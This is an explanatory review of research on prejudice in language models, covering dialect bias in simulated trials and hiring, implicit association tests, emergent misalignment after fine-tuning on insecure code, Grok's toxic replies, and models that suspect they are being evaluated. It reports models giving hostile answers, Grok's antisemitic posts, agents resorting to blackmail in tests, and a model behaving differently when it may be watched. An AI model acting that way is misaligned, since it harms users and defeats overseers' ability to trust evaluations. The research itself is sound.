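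To see what post-training had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5. They rated the models' top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose much more for direct questions about African Americans (from 0.22 to 1.05) than for dialect (from −1.15 to −1.03, which is not statistically significant). The comparison used only nine prompts per model, so it could have missed a modest improvement, and human feedback was not the only difference between the two models.

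The models' simulated decisions also varied with dialect. In one experiment, the only evidence in a criminal trial was a text written by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. A real case file would contain much more information, which might make dialect matter less.

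Hofmann and colleagues think developers' filters and human feedback target open racism, while common feedback datasets have no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. This fits the preference-training formula, in which training changes the odds between two replies only if their rewards differ.

### Dialect tests from 2026

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, ran a similar test on ten open models, some of them base models and some post-trained. They used 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English, and asked about the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective they calculated

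q = log p(adjective | dialect) − log p(adjective | standard American English)

with an adjustment for the adjective's length. For negative adjectives, q averaged 0.154 for African American English. Since e^0.154 is about 1.17, these adjectives were roughly 17% more likely than after the same statement in standard English. Positive adjectives were about 11% less likely. The bias appeared in nearly every model, but it was small. The average for negative adjectives was less than a fifth of a standard deviation from zero, and the effects of dialect were only modestly larger than those of replacing the statement with a trivial one, such as a liking for red or for blue.

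Some of the effect may come from unfamiliar text rather than prejudice. African American English made both "clean" and "dirty" more likely as descriptions of a roommate, which a stereotype wouldn't do. Abdullah and Orji also found that the varieties the models predicted worst had the most negative associations, with a correlation of 0.92, but they compared only four varieties. Unfamiliarity also doesn't easily explain why positive adjectives became less likely while negative ones became more likely.

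The models linked Nigerian Pidgin with negative adjectives such as "corrupt" and "foreign", but linked Nigerian Standard English with fewer negative adjectives than the American standard. Abdullah and Orji conclude that a dialect's prestige matters as well as its speakers' race. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and the models being tested may simply have favored its formal prose over tweets.

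In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three post-trained models rated tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together. This matters for uses such as hiring, where a model may have to rank candidates. Ratings of traits such as articulateness are harder to interpret, because a model may be judging a tweet's formality rather than its author.

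Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that models described African Americans favorably when asked about them directly. The two results are compatible, because one prompt named a dialect and the other a group of people. Post-training may have taught models to be careful when a prompt names the group but not when it names the dialect.

Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the bias on some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it saw tweets in pairs. Training can therefore reduce this kind of prejudice, but the effect may not extend far beyond the situations covered in training.

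### Passing a direct test and failing an indirect one

GPT-4 did very well on ordinary tests of bias. When a question didn't contain enough information to tell which of two people had done something, 98% of its answers stated this. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and seven other post-trained models a less direct test, based on one psychologists use to measure people's automatic associations.

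The model receives a shuffled list of words and must write one of two names or labels beside each. The words might concern careers and families, and the names might be Ben and Julia. A score of 1 means that the model followed the stereotype every time, 0 means that it showed no preference, and −1 means that it reversed the stereotype every time. If it gives Ben five of seven career words and Julia four of seven family words, the score is

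5/7 + 4/7 − 1 ≈ 0.29

The models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". Such a result shows that a model has learned the stereotype, but the task allows no neutral answer, and a model might respond by simply matching words that usually go together.

In a second test, the models had to make decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Ben and Julia, then had to assign one of them to lead a workshop on management and the other to lead one on weddings. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. The models' decisions were biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than their word associations. GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time. For example, it agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science.

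Word associations also predicted decisions. Each one-point rise in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt for this analysis, so the first answer may have influenced the second.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on newer models with 15 of the stereotypes, and compared the answers models gave immediately with those they gave after reasoning in writing.

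| Model family | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning reduced the bias by more than two-thirds in GPT and Claude but hardly changed it in Gemini or Llama. The GPT figures come from two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The Claude comparison is cleaner because it uses the same model, Opus 4.1, with reasoning on and off.

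Apsel and Jones then tried words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral in meaning but usually appear near unpleasant or pleasant words. Reasoning didn't reduce these associations, so it doesn't seem to suppress everything a model has picked up from word patterns. A likely explanation is that post-training taught some models a rule against stereotyping, which can override stereotyped associations without removing them. The models probably apply this rule more reliably when they have room to reason.

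### From insecure code to hostile answers

Hostility can also appear in a polite model after training on a different subject. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned post-trained models on coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. In one example, a user asks for a program that copies a file. The code in the answer also lets anyone on the computer change the copy, and the answer doesn't mention this. The fine-tuned models sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for one wish, a model might say it wished it could kill people who were dangerous to it. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Betley and others found it was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

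In control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to test a security scanner. The effect therefore depended on the model learning to give flawed code to someone who hadn't asked for it, much as in the inoculation experiments with rude Reddit replies.

OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers report that several features became more active in the misaligned versions. They called the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made GPT-4o more misaligned, and weakening it made GPT-4o less so.

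In pretraining documents, the same feature responds to quotations from "morally questionable characters". This suggests that the fine-tuning drew on a pattern the model already had. Showing that those quotations caused the misalignment would require pretraining a model without them and repeating the experiment. The finding also isn't specific to 4chan, because novels, histories and crime reports quote plenty of bad people. A filter for abusive forums would therefore leave much of this material in place.

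Marks and colleagues report that the direction for the character trait "evil" breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, and that each feature responds to pretraining text about its subject.

### A bad character or worn-away training?

One explanation for emergent misalignment, based on the persona selection model, is that the training selects a bad character. Someone who secretly puts flaws in other people's code is probably malicious, so training the Assistant on answers that do this makes it more like a malicious person in general. The toxic persona feature supports this explanation.

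Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues instead that the training erodes the model's earlier alignment, so the base model's behavior returns. Giordani compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model: the base model, the post-trained model, and the post-trained model after fine-tuning on insecure code. The base model and the insecure-code model assigned similar probabilities to the answer about killing dangerous people, while the post-trained model assigned it a much lower probability.

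However, the same pattern appears with harmless text. The table gives the average log-probability of answers from four datasets. A number closer to zero means the model assigned the answers a higher probability.

| Answers | Base | Post-trained | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | −95 | −124 | −82 |
| Truthful answers to trivia | −43 | −77 | −34 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | −171 | −235 | −165 |
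| Insecure code | −50 | −105 | −18 |

Post-training made both truthful and harmful answers less likely, and training on insecure code made both more likely again. Giordani acknowledges that the harmless and harmful datasets showed no significant difference. Post-training may have made any wording unlike the model's own improbable, and further training may have partly reversed this. The probabilities are therefore weak evidence that safety training in particular wore away.

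Giordani also measured activations along the line from the base model to the post-trained one. From about layer 30 onwards, the misaligned model's activations moved back towards the base model's. But this measures movement only along that line, so a model whose activations had moved somewhere new could also score closer to the base model without resembling it in other ways.

Another test compared the weight changes that insecure code would cause when the user had asked for it and when the user hadn't. The changes often pointed in opposite directions, although the answers were identical. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because Giordani subtracted the average of all the examples before comparing them. With two groups of equal size, that makes any consistent difference between them look like opposition. Giordani presents the result as suggestive, and it fits the other explanation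 at least as well, because the same code is evidence of a different character depending on whether anyone requested it.

The two explanations imply different behavior after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only wears away post-training, hostile answers can become as common as they were in the base model, but no more common. Suppose a base model answers a question with a threat 1% of the time and post-training lowers this to 0.01%. If fine-tuning on insecure code then raises it to 10%, erosion can't be the whole explanation. A model that had reverted should also sound like many different people, most of them harmless, as a base model does, while one that had taken on a bad character should be malicious more consistently.

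The OpenAI team also reported emergent misalignment in models that had no safety training, which is hard to explain as the loss of safety training. Together with the control experiments and the effects of the toxic persona feature, this makes selection of a bad character the better explanation. Erosion of safety training could still add to the misalignment, especially when the fine-tuning is long or careless.

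### How Grok answers people who swear at it

Public conversations can show how a model behaves outside an experiment. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to people on the social network X when they mention it. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok between March and October 2025. Many users asked it to settle political arguments, so it often replied in heated threads.

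The Detoxify classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, as toxic. Three people then read all 366. Most were obscene or insulting, and the classifier found no threats or attacks on identity groups. Users had usually prompted the toxic replies in some way. Some had asked Grok to play a character, for example by translating a post about floods in the style of a rapper, with added swearing. In other cases, Grok copied a hostile user's tone. One user asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water and then swore at Grok, which gave a scientific explanation full of swear words.

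We would expect roughly this if post-training had made abuse rarer everywhere but left it most likely where people online are abusive. We would also expect it from a chatbot that follows instructions about style. The annotators read only the replies that the classifier had flagged, so we can't tell from their work how often Grok stays civil when someone swears at it. Comparing its replies to hostile and friendly users on the same subjects would better test the first explanation.

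The true rate of toxic replies is probably higher than the one Migliarini and colleagues measured. They call their figure a lower bound because moderators may have removed the worst replies before the team could collect them. In July 2025, for example, Grok wrote a series of antisemitic posts, and xAI deleted many of them. xAI partly blamed an instruction telling Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so a developer's prompt can encourage mirroring too.

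### Is knowing a slur the same as being willing to use it?

Most adults know slurs that they never say, and a moderator who didn't know them would be bad at the job. Similarly, a model that completes "a person who says this tends to be" with an insult may be predicting what a prejudiced society would write. This knowledge of prejudice can be useful. Bai and colleagues point out that a model with no measurable bias might be unable to detect stereotypes.

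A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way in certain circumstances, so evidence for one has to come from behavior. The adjective probabilities are therefore weak evidence, and Abdullah and Orji say that they did not measure decisions. The simulated verdicts and job recommendations are better evidence. Apsel and Jones describe a growing view in psychology that people's automatic associations reflect patterns in their surroundings more than personal attitudes. The same may be true of models, but it makes no difference to a job applicant whom a model ranks lower because of such a pattern.

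Rarity is a good reason to think Grok's swearing hardly matters, since the classifier found it in about one reply in 1,100, often after a user had invited it. That reasoning is much weaker for the effect of dialect. In the simulated trials, writing in African American English would add about 66 convictions per 1,000 defendants without anyone provoking the model, and a defendant who sees only one verdict can't tell that the dialect made a difference. Rare behavior can also matter when a single case does great harm, as with the agents that resorted to blackmail in tests.

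### Prejudice that post-training adds

Some of the prejudice in polite models arises during post-training rather than being left over from pretraining. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) tested a model before and after post-training with a word-association task like the one Bai and colleagues used. An unbiased model would pair "black" with negative words half the time. The base model did so 64.1% of the time, and the post-trained model 91.4%.

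The study suggests that the post-trained model treated "black" and "white" as colours, so whatever it had learned about avoiding racial bias didn't apply. When the prompts used names associated with race instead, the bias figure for post-trained models fell to 38.5%. Post-training seems to have made the model less likely to interpret an ambiguous word as a reference to race.

Preference training could also add bias through its data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on text in African American English and often preferred standard English. A developer who trained a model with such a reward model would teach it to prefer standard English, whatever was in the corpus. Bai and colleagues suggest that asking people to compare answers may amplify bias in comparisons, though they didn't test this. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue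 in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can develop new biases as they explore different choices.

To find out where a bias came from, researchers need to run the same test on a model before and after each stage of training. Most of the studies of prejudice here tested finished models, so they can show that a model is biased after post-training, but not whether the bias came from the web.

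### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. It may have considered this without believing it or acting on it. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, though, its good behavior in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Bad behavior can also mislead, since a model might do something in an obviously invented scenario that it wouldn't do to a real person.

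This could also affect the tests of prejudice. The word-association task closely resembles a famous psychology test, and a model that reasons before answering has more opportunity to recognise it. That could explain part of the drop in bias that Apsel and Jones found, including why it appeared only for social stereotypes. Tests based on dialect are harder to recognise, especially if the text appears in an ordinary job application among many. Records of real use, such as Grok's replies, largely avoid the problem, but only if researchers can collect them before anyone deletes the worst ones.
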